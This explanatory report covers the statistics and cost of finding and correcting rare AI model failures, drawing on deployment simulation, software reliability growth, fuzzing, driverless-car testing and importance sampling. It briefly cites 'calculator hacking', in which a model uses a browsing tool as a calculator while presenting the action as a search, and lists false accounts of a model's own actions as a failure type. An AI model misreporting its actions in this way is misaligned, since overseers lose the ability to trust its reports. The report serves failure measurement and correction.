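# What it costs to correct AI models from their failures as failures become rare

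## The correction loop and the price of one failure

Companies that build AI models spend much of their effort correcting them. When someone notices a failure, such as a wrong sum, unsafe code or a false account of what the model has just done, the company trains the model on that case and others like it, checks that the new version does better, and releases it. Then the search for failures starts again on the new version. This cycle is the correction loop. It depends on finding failures, which become rarer as the model improves. If a model fails once in 100 runs, a few tens of thousands of runs will produce several hundred failures. If it fails once in 100,000 runs, finding the same number takes a thousand times as many runs, and a person or an automated system has to check every output.

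### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for server code that checks a secret token, a kind of long password that one program sends to another. The obvious way is to compare the received token with the stored one using the language's ordinary equality operator. That operator typically stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with a correct beginning takes very slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who can measure the delays can work out the token piece by piece. Most languages offer a safer comparison function that takes the same time wherever the difference is. The assistant nearly always uses the safer function, but occasionally it writes the insecure version.

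To correct this, the developer first draws, say, a million requests for server code from past use and has the model answer each one. Each answer is a trial, meaning a model run in which the failure could occur. (Any request for server code counts, since the assistant may decide that the code needs such a check.) The failure rate, written p, is the share of trials that end in failure. A million answers are too many for people to read, so an automated grader, often another language model with written instructions, marks the suspicious ones. A flagged example is an output that a grader, a user or an employee has marked as suspicious. Some flags are false alarms, such as an ordinary comparison of two colour names, so a security engineer reads each flagged example and checks whether the value really is secret and whether an outsider could time the check. If both are true, the example is a confirmed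 failure. The developer pairs it with a corrected answer, trains the model on the pair, retests the model on fresh requests from the same source, and releases it. Users' requests to the new version supply the next trials.

OpenAI does much of this on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team uses the results to forecast each kind. After release, the team runs the same graders on live traffic and compares the results with the forecasts. The study used about 1.3 million conversations. Because it is about measurement, it covers the loop's running, flagging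 and rechecking steps but leaves out training.

Ten confirmed failures may have ten separate causes or share one. A failure mode is a group of failures with a single underlying cause, which one correction could remove together. For example, the assistant may write the insecure comparison mainly in one programming language because old tutorials for that language are full of it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such clustering in school mathematics. They turned word problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, filled each template in about 100,000 ways, and recorded where three small models went wrong. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low involved one value, the fraction 2/7. In a recipe problem, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came when the recipe called for one part water, which triggered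 an unwarranted unit conversion. These are among the most striking cases, and failures in some other templates were much more spread out. The team also took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which filters out one-off slips and makes the remaining failures look more orderly than single answers would.

### A failure rate belongs to its inputs

A failure rate is close to meaningless without the distribution of inputs it was measured on. If one request for server code in 1,000 involves checking a secret, and the assistant gets 1% of those wrong, the rate of this failure is 1% on secret-checking requests and one in 100,000 on all requests for server code. The same assistant might fail on 30% of prompts that a tester wrote specifically to trip it up, and all three rates would be correct.

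OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) contrasts prompts that testers pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial with a representative sample of traffic. The picked prompts are useful for seeing how a model behaves under stress, but they are poor at forecasting how often it will misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues checked this on kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one release to the next. Replaying representative conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts predicted it in 7 of 13, about as often as guessing would.

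The inputs also include whatever surrounds the prompt. The same study's largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web-browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The study forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of that gap to differences between the replayed environment and the real one, and less of it to the users' messages.

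### How many trials

Three pieces of arithmetic cover most of what follows. All of them assume that the developer draws trials independently from one fixed distribution.

At a failure rate of p, collecting k failures takes about k/p trials. Collecting 500 failures therefore takes about 50,000 trials at a failure rate of 1%, and 50 million at 0.001%. The actual number for 500 failures will usually be within 10% of this estimate, but the number for a single failure varies far more. After 1/p trials, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none. The assurance company DNV points out in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that ordinary testing can spend most of its budget on uneventful scenarios. At a failure rate of 0.001%, 99.999% of trials are uneventful, and the developer pays to generate and check all of them.

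Measuring p is a separate job. In n trials the expected number of failures is np, and chance makes the count vary by about the square root of np. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np). Setting this equal to a desired relative error d and solving for n gives

n ≈ 1/(p d²).

Estimating a failure rate p from n trials with a relative error of d takes 1/d² failures (np), whatever the failure rate. An error of 10% therefore takes 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, that means ten million trials, the figure Kim and colleagues give for this case. "Error" here means one standard error, so the estimate will fall within 10% of the true rate about two times in three. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 failures, or 38 million trials.

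Tests often turn up no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above 3% but cannot claim that the rate is zero. 300,000 clean trials of the coding assistant are compatible with both a perfect model and one that fails once in 100,000 runs.

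By the same reasoning, a million-sample test is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, as OpenAI warns. The chance of seeing even one case is about 10%.

### Three uses of a failure

A developer may want failures to estimate how often the model fails, to use as training examples, or to prove that a fix worked. Each purpose requires a different number of failures and allows different ways of finding them.

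| What the developer wants | Failures seen | Trials at p = 1% | Trials at p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 failures to train on | 500 | 50,000 | 50 million |
| An estimate of the rate with a 10% standard error | 100 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Proof that the rate fell, when the true fall is 20% | about 99 | 12,400 | 12.4 million |
| Proof that the rate fell, when the new model never fails | 0 | 300 | 300,000 |

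Where a failure comes from matters least when it is used as a training example. The model learns the same thing from the insecure comparison whether it came from a random sample or from a prompt written to provoke it. Variety matters more. If 82% of 500 failures share one cause, as with the juggler's 2/7, then 410 of them are examples of the same mistake and only 90 are left for everything else. The figure of 500 is illustrative, and a single narrow failure mode may need far fewer examples.

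Estimating a failure rate has stricter requirements. The failures have to come from a known distribution, because the developer needs the number of trials as well as the number of failures. DNV notes that when a test deliberately oversamples risky scenarios, the tester has to correct for the altered sampling before using the share of failures as the real-world rate.

Proving that a fix worked is the step whose cost is hardest to predict, because it depends on the size of the improvement. The best-known worked example is driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, treating each mile as a trial. Its benchmark is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than this,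 which is the rule of three again. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20%, at the same confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe 96 deaths. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet were only 5% safer.

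The same formulas apply to the coding assistant. Suppose its old failure rate was one in 100,000. If a correction removes the insecure comparison entirely, 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that the rate has fallen, and 3 million would show that it has fallen at least tenfold. Detecting a correction that removes a fifth of the failures takes about 12.4 million trials, and detecting one that removes a twentieth takes about 235 million. These figures assume that the developer knows the old rate exactly. Usually the old rate is an estimate, so the comparison takes even more trials.

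Waymo's robotaxis have since shown a safety improvement with far fewer miles than the billions in the RAND calculation. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be chance. Fewer miles were enough because the comparison includes serious injuries, which are more common than deaths, and because the improvement is about 95%, rather than the 20% in the RAND calculation. Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to the streets where its cars drive, because crash rates vary a lot from place to place. A developer with a large improvement on a failure that is not too rare can likewise show that its fix works with relatively little testing, but a small improvement or a very rare outcome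 would again require testing on the scale RAND calculated.

### What one failure costs

Trials are only part of the bill. The price of one confirmed failure has four parts: running the model, screening its outputs, expert confirmation, and any harm that the failure does. If the grader misses nothing, then roughly

price = (cost of a run + cost of screening it) / p + cost of one expert review / precision + harm,

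where precision is the share of flagged examples that are real failures.

Expert time is the part of the correction loop with public prices. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed typical pay for coding evaluation on 5 December 2026 as $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60, based on 221 advertised rates. Recruiters were offering other specialists more, up to $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. These rates are offers to workers, and a lab that hires through a recruiting platform presumably also pays the platform.

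This example uses the median hourly rate in the formula, with invented but plausible numbers for the rest. A run and its screening cost one cent together, a security engineer needs 20 minutes for each flagged example, and half of the flagged examples are real. Expert review then costs $40 per confirmed failure. At a failure rate of 1%, running and screening add $1, for a total of $41. At one in 100,000, they add $1,000, for a total of $1,040. Five hundred failures therefore cost about $20,000 in the first case and $520,000 in the second. Computation costs as much as expert review at a failure rate of one in 4,000, and more at lower rates. If the experts are attorneys at $400 an hour, the two costs are equal at about one in 27,000. The totals for the rare case are probably too low, because a grader's precision tends to drop as real failures become rarer, which raises the cost of expert review.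 Longer trials raise the price much more. If each trial is an agent's working session that costs a dollar, running the model alone costs $100,000 per failure at a rate of one in 100,000.

Harm depends on where the failure happens. When an assistant writes insecure code in a test, the code goes into a log and nobody runs it. When it gives the same code to a user, the run adds nothing to the cost of correction, because it was part of the service anyway, but the user's server may be open to attack until someone notices. Users are also harmed by failures that nobody flags, and the developer never learns of those. With cars, failures in use can kill people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 fatalities along the way.

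## How the cost of further improvement grows

When a model's failure rate halves, each new failure takes twice as many trials to find. The cost of the next halving also depends on how many failures the developer has to find. If that number halves each time too, every halving costs the same. If it stays constant, each halving costs twice as much as the last, and if it grows, the cost rises even faster. Which of these happens depends on how the failures divide among failure modes.

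In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two self-driving systems that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first has 100 failure modes that each occur once in 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 that each occur once in 100 billion miles. Engineers test both systems for a billion miles and fix every mode they see. Each of the first system's modes would come up about ten times, so the engineers very probably fix them all. They see only about 1% of the second system's modes, and fixing those raises its average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

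### A fixed number of failures per halving

The simplest assumption is that a halving always takes the same number of failures, k. Collecting them takes k/p trials, as before. With k = 200 and a starting rate of 1%, the first halving takes 20,000 trials, the second 40,000, and the seventh 1.28 million. Together, seven halvings take

20,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64) = 2.54 million trials

and bring the rate down to one failure in 12,800. They use only 1,400 failures, and the last 200 account for half of the trials.

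In general, reducing the failure rate from p₀ to p takes k(1/p − 1/p₀) trials, which is close to k/p once p is far below p₀. The failure rate is then inversely proportional to the total number of trials, so making a model ten times as reliable takes ten times as many trials. The cost of expert review rises much more slowly. At $40 per confirmed failure, as in the earlier example, review costs $8,000 each time the failure rate is halved. The cost of running and screening trials, at one cent each, rises from $200 for the first halving to $12,800 for the seventh.

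### Equally common failure modes

Suppose instead that the failures come from M modes, all equally common, and that the developer fixes each one the first time it appears. Each mode then has a rate of p₀/M, and the chance that it stays hidden for n trials is about e^(−p₀n/M). The expected failure rate after n trials is therefore

p = p₀ e^(−p₀n/M).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, so the failure rate halves every 0.69 M/p₀ trials or so. With 1,000 modes and a starting rate of 1%, each halving takes about 69,300 trials. The developer finds 500 failures during the first halving, 250 during the second, and only about 8 during the seventh. Each failure takes more trials to find, but the developer needs fewer of them because fixing each one removes a larger share of the remaining failure rate. Seven halvings take 485,000 trials, less than a fifth of the 2.54 million needed if every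 halving required 200 failures.

The half-life also explains why Koopman's two systems differ. For the system with 100 modes, the half-life is 69 million miles, so a billion miles of testing covers more than 14 half-lives. For the system with 100,000 modes, it is 69 billion miles, so the same test covers about a seventieth of a half-life.

The steady decline ends when only a few modes remain, because the developer cannot fix half a mode. With s modes left, the failure rate is s·p₀/M, and the next failure takes M/(s·p₀) trials on average. Adding up these waits from M modes down to one gives

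(M/p₀) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) = (M/p₀) · H(M),

where H(M), the harmonic number, is roughly the natural logarithm of M plus 0.577. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who buys packets with random coupons inside and wants a full set. The last few coupons take a long time because almost every packet contains one that the collector already has. For 1,000 modes, H(M) is about 7.49, so finding all of them takes about 749,000 trials. The first 990 take 456,000 of these, the last ten take 293,000, and the very last one takes 100,000. A developer who only wants a low failure rate can stop before the last ten, which together cause one failure in 10,000 trials. Someone who has to be sure that none is left, perhaps because any of them could kill a person, has to pay for the whole set.

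### Modes of very unequal frequency

In real software, some faults cause failures far more often than others. Engineers have studied the consequences for decades as software reliability growth, the rise in a program's reliability as its developers fix the faults that show up in testing or use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. Between the 50th failure and the 100th, the estimated mean time to the next failure roughly doubled, from 375 seconds to 776, while total testing time more than quadrupled, from about 10,100 seconds to 42,000. Those fifty fixes roughly halved the failure rate, but they took more than three times as much testing as the system had undergone up to the 50th failure.

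Their explanation is that common faults tend to be found first. As debugging continues, the remaining faults become harder to find, and removing one does less good because it was causing fewer failures. If all faults are equally common, the remaining ones still become harder to find, but removing each one does the same amount of good.

The best-known measurements of this unevenness come from IBM. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces a table that Adams published in 1984, which sorts the faults in nine large products by how often each would cause a failure. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of running. In one product, 0.7% of the faults would each cause a failure about every 19 months. Multiplying the number of faults in each class by their rate shows that the most common 1.9% caused about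 66% of that product's failures, and the rarest 34% caused less than 1%. Few studies since could repeat this, because most fault records do not include how much people used the software. IBM's records did, because the company charged customers by machine usage (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Language model failures can be uneven too, as the juggler's 2/7 showed.

The table also shows what each halving would require if engineers fixed every fault in that product when it first appeared. The times in the right-hand column are months of running, totaled across all customers' machines.

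| Halving | 200 failures each time | 1,000 equally common modes | Adams's IBM product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 trials | 69,300 trials | 37 months |
| Second | 40,000 trials | 69,300 trials | 140 months |
| Third | 80,000 trials | 69,300 trials | 580 months |
| Fourth | 160,000 trials | 69,300 trials | 1,740 months |

For the IBM product, each halving of the failure rate takes three to four times as long as the one before, because failures become rarer and the engineers need more of them. If the product had 1,000 faults, the engineers would have to fix 22 for the first halving, 39 for the second, 85 for the third and 129 for the fourth. These figures are approximate, since the table groups the faults into only eight classes.

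#### A ceiling on the failure rate

A developer who does not know how common each mode is can still calculate the worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate a bound that they first derived in 1996. Take a mode that causes failures at a rate of λ per trial. It gets through n trials unseen with a probability of e^(−λn), and if it does, it goes on causing failures at the rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after n trials is therefore

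λ e^(−λn).

If the mode is common, this is small because the developer has almost certainly found it. If the mode is very rare, this is small because it hardly ever causes a failure. The maximum lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/n, and putting that back into the formula gives 1/(e n), where e is about 2.718. No mode can contribute more than this, so if the model started with N modes, the expected failure rate is at most

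N / (e n).

With 1,000 failure modes, the expected failure rate is at most one in 2,700 after a million trials and one in 100,000 after about 37 million. This bound holds however common each mode is, but it assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that modes do not overlap, that fixing one leaves the others unchanged, and that each fix works immediately. If a mode has to cause d failures before the developer can fix it, the bound for N modes and n trials becomes N d/(e n). With d = 5, reaching one in 100,000 takes about 184 million trials instead of 37 million.

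This upper bound halves whenever the number of trials doubles. The IBM product's failure rate fell more slowly than that but stayed below the bound because it started far below it. After the failure rate had halved once, it was about 23 times lower than the bound, and after it had halved four times, it was less than three times lower. The rate cannot keep falling more slowly than the bound, because the two would eventually meet.

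The bound is useful only if N is finite and the developer has some idea of its size. Koopman doubts that N is finite in any practical sense. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that things that are each common in training data, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign, can combine into situations that call for different behaviour. When a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then drive on, but when a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman argues that there are so many of these combinations that their total risk remains significant, even though each one is very unlikely.

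#### Why each new bug can cost a doubling

Under one particular spread of frequencies, each halving of the failure rate again takes a fixed number of failures. Suppose there are as many modes with rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and so on for rarer modes. After n trials, the developer has found most modes more common than 1/n and few of the rarer ones. Doubling n extends the search to modes half as common. There are as many of these as the previous doubling added, so the developer finds the same number of new modes and the failure rate halves. About 660 modes for every tenfold step in frequency would give the 200 failures per halving assumed earlier.

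Security researchers have found a similar pattern in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated what the fuzzers would have found if they had generated inputs 2, 4, 8 or more times as fast. Each doubling of speed added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. Twice as many machines could find the same vulnerabilities in half the time, but finding additional ones in a fixed time took exponentially more machines. In their illustration, a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. After the company fixes those, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

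Böhme and Falk say this is an empirical regularity that depends on how common the bugs are. It fails if all bugs are equally likely or if only one is left. When they simulated bugs with roughly the even spread described above, the curves resembled the measured ones. For some programs, they measured even slower growth in how much of the program the fuzzer had explored.

Their result also applies only to an unchanged fuzzer. When they asked practitioners about it, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the fuzzing needed by orders of magnitude. Choosing when to test can also reduce it, though by less. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated extra fuzzing sessions under five strategies. The most efficient used about 92 sessions per vulnerability found, while another used about 180.

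A saving like that pays for only one more halving if each halving costs twice as much as the last. A method that finds different failures can do better than one that only finds the same failures faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the search for vulnerabilities with two numbers, one for the initial rate of discovery and one for how quickly discoveries become harder. In its simulations, a simple random fuzzer stops finding anything after a few months, while more inventive searchers are still finding vulnerabilities after ten years.

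### Fixing related failures together

A developer can also make improvement cheaper by fixing more with each correction. Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Ottawa argue this in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They call the usual correction loop a reactive flywheel, because each correction responds to an error that has already appeared. In their proactive flywheel, the developer works out which general requirement the error violated and corrects how the model handles that requirement as a whole.

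Chang and colleagues' main example is about driving. In 2023 a car under automated control crashed into a parked fire truck that had its lights on, and someone died. In 2025 a car failed to respond properly to a stopped school bus. Chang and colleagues know of no further reports of crashes like the first, so they infer that the manufacturer probably patched the fire truck case without fixing the underlying weakness in handling public service vehicles stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby. On this view, correcting for that whole category would have prevented the second failure.

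The example does not show that one system received a narrow patch and then failed in a related way. According to the headlines of the cited news stories, the 2023 car was a Tesla on Autopilot, while the 2025 car was a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (FSD), a different product, when it knocked down child-sized dummies.

#### The calculation

The general mathematical argument starts with M scenarios that the model cannot handle, divided evenly among K factors. A factor is a failure mode as defined in this report. For example, the factor "stopped public service vehicles" includes the fire truck and school bus scenarios. In each round, one of the M scenarios comes up at random, and the developer attempts a correction if the model cannot yet handle it. A reactive correction succeeds with probability p_R and fixes only that scenario. A proactive correction succeeds with probability p_P and fixes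 every scenario that shares its factor. Chang and colleagues assume that p_P is lower than p_R because a broad correction is harder.

With s scenarios left, the chance that a round removes one reactively is (s/M)·p_R. The waits add up as in the coupon collector's problem, and the same reasoning applies to groups, so the expected numbers of rounds until nothing is left are

reactive: (M/p_R) · H(M)

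proactive: (K/p_P) · H(K).

Take 1,000 scenarios and a 50% chance that a patch works. The reactive developer needs about 15,000 rounds. If the scenarios fall into 100 groups of ten and a group correction works only 10% of the time, the proactive developer needs about 5,200. Proactive correction takes fewer rounds whenever

p_P / p_R ≥ K·H(K) / (M·H(M)).

In this example the right-hand side is 0.069, so group corrections are the better choice if they succeed at least 3.5% of the time. Without useful grouping, K equals M, and group corrections would have to succeed as often as narrow ones.

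Most of these rounds involve no engineering work, because the model already handles the scenario that comes up. The reactive developer attempts about M/p_R = 2,000 corrections and the proactive developer K/p_P = 1,000. Each halving of the failure rate takes about 1,390 rounds reactively and 690 proactively. The proactive developer therefore has a twofold advantage on both measures, compared with a nearly threefold advantage in total rounds. If a group correction costs more than twice as much to attempt as a patch, the proactive developer spends more on engineering but less on waiting.

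Chang and colleagues also calculate the backlog of errors that have appeared but that the developer has not yet fixed. They point out that engineers have to track, prioritise and retest every such error. In the example, the proactive backlog is larger at first because nine out of ten attempts fail. It peaks at about 230 scenarios after 710 rounds, while the reactive backlog peaks at 250 after 1,390. After 5,000 rounds, about 7 known errors remain unfixed in the proactive case and 75 in the reactive one. The proactive approach reduces the backlog much more when groups are larger and broad corrections are more reliable. With ten groups of 100 and a 33% chance of success, the proactive backlog peaks at only about 7.

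When every group contains a single scenario, the paper's own formulas make the proactive backlog worse than the reactive one whenever the proactive success rate, p_P, is lower than the reactive rate, p_R, as the paper assumes. The paper wrongly states that the proactive backlog is no worse even in this case. With p_P at 10% and p_R at 50%, it would peak at about 700 instead of 250.

#### When patching is enough

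Chang and colleagues accept that reactive patching suits some situations. After a serious incident, a developer needs a quick, targeted fix. Patching may also be enough if the possible errors are few and easy to list, if they do not form meaningful groups, or if correcting a group is orders of magnitude harder than correcting errors individually. For a narrow task such as recognising a fixed set of objects, good training and test data may make a separate proactive process unnecessary. Some goals are also too vague to turn into requirements. A meme generator, for example, is meant to produce memes that go viral, but what goes viral keeps changing, so user feedback may be the best guide.

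They also consider that a model trained on enough separate patches might work out the general rule by itself. In their terms, this would reduce the scenarios to a smaller number of factors, but the developer would still have to wait for the right combinations to appear. How far a correction spreads beyond its own example depends partly on the training method.

Using the proposal in practice requires a structured map of the conditions in which the system has to work, which the researchers call a test space. They suggest building it from written requirements, such as government guidance on automated driving and the California driver's handbook, with language models helping to extract the factors. They leave several problems open, including how to represent those factors, match errors to them and choose a remedy. They have not measured K, p_R or p_P in any deployed system, so the calculation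 shows under what conditions proactive correction would be cheaper, but not how often those conditions hold.

### How the grouping argument depends on its assumptions

Chang and colleagues assume that every scenario is equally likely and that training never undoes earlier corrections. They say both assumptions are optimistic and affect the reactive and proactive approaches equally.

When failures with the same cause differ in frequency, a proactive developer has an advantage that the equal-frequency calculation leaves out, because the common failure gives early warning of the rare one. Suppose a car mishandles fire trucks once in 10,000 trips and school buses once in 10 million, for the same reason. A reactive developer will wait about 10 million trips to see the school bus failure once. A proactive developer can start after the first fire truck failure and, at a 10% success rate, will have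 corrected both after about 100,000 trips. But if every scenario in a group is rare, there is no early warning. A group that appears once in 10 million trips takes about 100 million trips to correct at a 10% success rate, while a single scenario of the same frequency takes about 20 million at 50%.

Forgetting slows both approaches by the same factor if every successful update does the same amount of damage. If each correction brings back half an old scenario on average, it creates half a job, which creates a quarter of a job, and so on, so the total doubles. The reactive developer then needs 2,000 successful corrections instead of 1,000, and the proactive developer needs 200 instead of 100. But the proactive developer's broad corrections may well disturb the model more. If each one brought back 0.95 of a scenario on average, the proactive developer would also need 2,000, and if each brought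 back one or more, the work would never end. Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

The calculation is most sensitive to the assumption that a successful group correction removes the whole group. Suppose it removes nine of the ten scenarios, and the developer patches the remaining one when it appears, with the usual 50% chance of success. Removing every scenario then takes about 11,800 rounds instead of 5,200, because the developer has to wait for 100 leftover scenarios to appear. The failure rate still falls quickly at first, since most of the scenarios disappear with their groups. An incomplete group correction therefore still helps a great deal if the developer would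 be satisfied with a tenfold improvement, but most of the saving in rounds is lost if every scenario has to be removed.

Waymo's recall over school buses shows that even a correction for one specific situation can be incomplete. Under the recall, in December 2025, the company updated its software because its cars could slow down or stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drive past it. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating all the affected cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools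 in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, so a later change may have solved the problem.

Koopman argues that retraining on a known failure does not always fix it, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network handles everything from camera images to steering. With such a network, he suggests, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would correct a particular faulty behavior.

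## Importance sampling for rare failures

The calculations so far assume that the developer draws trials from ordinary use, where failures are rare. Importance sampling draws them from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, where failures are more common, and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change. In the best case, this can reduce the number of trials needed from millions to a few thousand, but the estimate can also be far too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

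### The estimator

Let P(x) be the probability of trial x in real use and Q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if the trial ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x) f(x) over all possible trials. To estimate it, the developer draws n trials from Q and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a trial 500 times as common, that trial counts for one five-hundredth as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because the two changes cancel. Trial x turns up with probability Q(x) and then adds f(x) P(x)/Q(x), so its average contribution is

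Q(x) · f(x) P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) f(x),

which is its contribution to the real failure rate. This works only if Q(x) is above zero for every trial that could fail in real use.

Suppose again that one request for server code in 1,000 involves checking a secret, that the coding assistant gets 1% of those wrong, and that it never writes the insecure comparison otherwise. Its failure rate is one in 100,000. The developer builds a test in which half of the requests involve a secret, so each of those requests has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 trials, about 5,000 involve a secret and about 50 fail. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000. Ten thousand ordinary trials would probably contain no failures. A 10% standard error takes about 20,000 trials with this test, instead of 10 million ordinary ones.

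The ideal proposal would draw nothing but failures, each in proportion to how often it happens in real use:

Q*(x) = P(x) f(x)/p.

Every failure would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single trial would give the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p and which trials fail. Practical methods try to approximate it by making failures common while keeping them in their natural proportions.

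### When the proposal misses a region

Suppose the developer was wrong about the other requests, and once in a million requests the assistant adds a secret check that nobody asked for and uses the insecure comparison. The overall failure rate is then 11 in a million, and about 9% of the failures come from requests that the developer thought were safe. The table shows how many trials are needed for a 10% standard error, depending on how much of the sample involves secrets.

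| Share of trials involving a secret | Failures per 100,000 trials | Trials needed if other requests never fail | Trials needed if they fail once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (real use) | 1 | 10 million | 9.1 million |
| 9% | 90 | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 50% | 500 | 20,000 | 1.7 million |
| 91% | 910 | 11,000 | 9.1 million |
| 99% | 990 | 10,000 | 82.5 million |

Going from 50% to 99% nearly doubles the failures in the sample, but in the last column it raises the requirement to 82.5 million trials, nine times as many as ordinary sampling needs. The increase comes from the weights. Other requests make up 99.9% of real use but only 1% of this sample, so each has a weight of 99.9. In a sample of 100,000, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of these other requests fails. If one does, the estimate is about 90 times too high. If none does, the estimate is about 9% too low, while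 the standard error calculated from the spread of the observed weights is only 3%. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because rare, very large overestimates balance the many underestimates. If these other requests caused nine tenths of the failures, the usual estimate would be ten times too low and would look just as precise.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

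variance = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's trials that fail, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the sample differs from the natural mix. The first term falls as r rises, and the second grows when the proposal undersamples some failures. In the 99% row, the first term is about 100 and the second is about 825,000.

The 91% row divides the sample in proportion to where failures come from, which saves no trials compared with ordinary sampling. The developer can choose the kind of request but not whether the assistant fails on it, so the assistant still succeeds in most trials of either kind. The best split is 9% secrets and 91% other requests, because failures are so rare among the other requests that measuring their rate takes far more trials.

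A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share λ of the trials from real use:

Q_mix(x) = (1 − λ) Q(x) + λ P(x).

Since Q_mix(x) is never less than λ P(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 10%, the largest possible weight is 10, and the estimate never needs more than about ten times as many trials as ordinary sampling. If the developer had tested only requests involving secrets, no number of trials would have given the right rate. If 10% of the trials are drawn from real traffic, 8.3 million trials are enough. But the mixture does not make failures on requests without secrets easier to find. Of 100,000 trials, only 10,000 come from real traffic, and the chance that at least one of them exposes such a failure is about 1%.

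### Sampling over inputs

In the example, the developer knew which requests were risky, but usually a program has to find them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on very small models with one, two or four layers. Language models write text in tokens (unrelated to secret tokens), which are words or parts of words. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's top choice after a random input, such as a string of English words or hexadecimal characters. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 model calls to estimate them.

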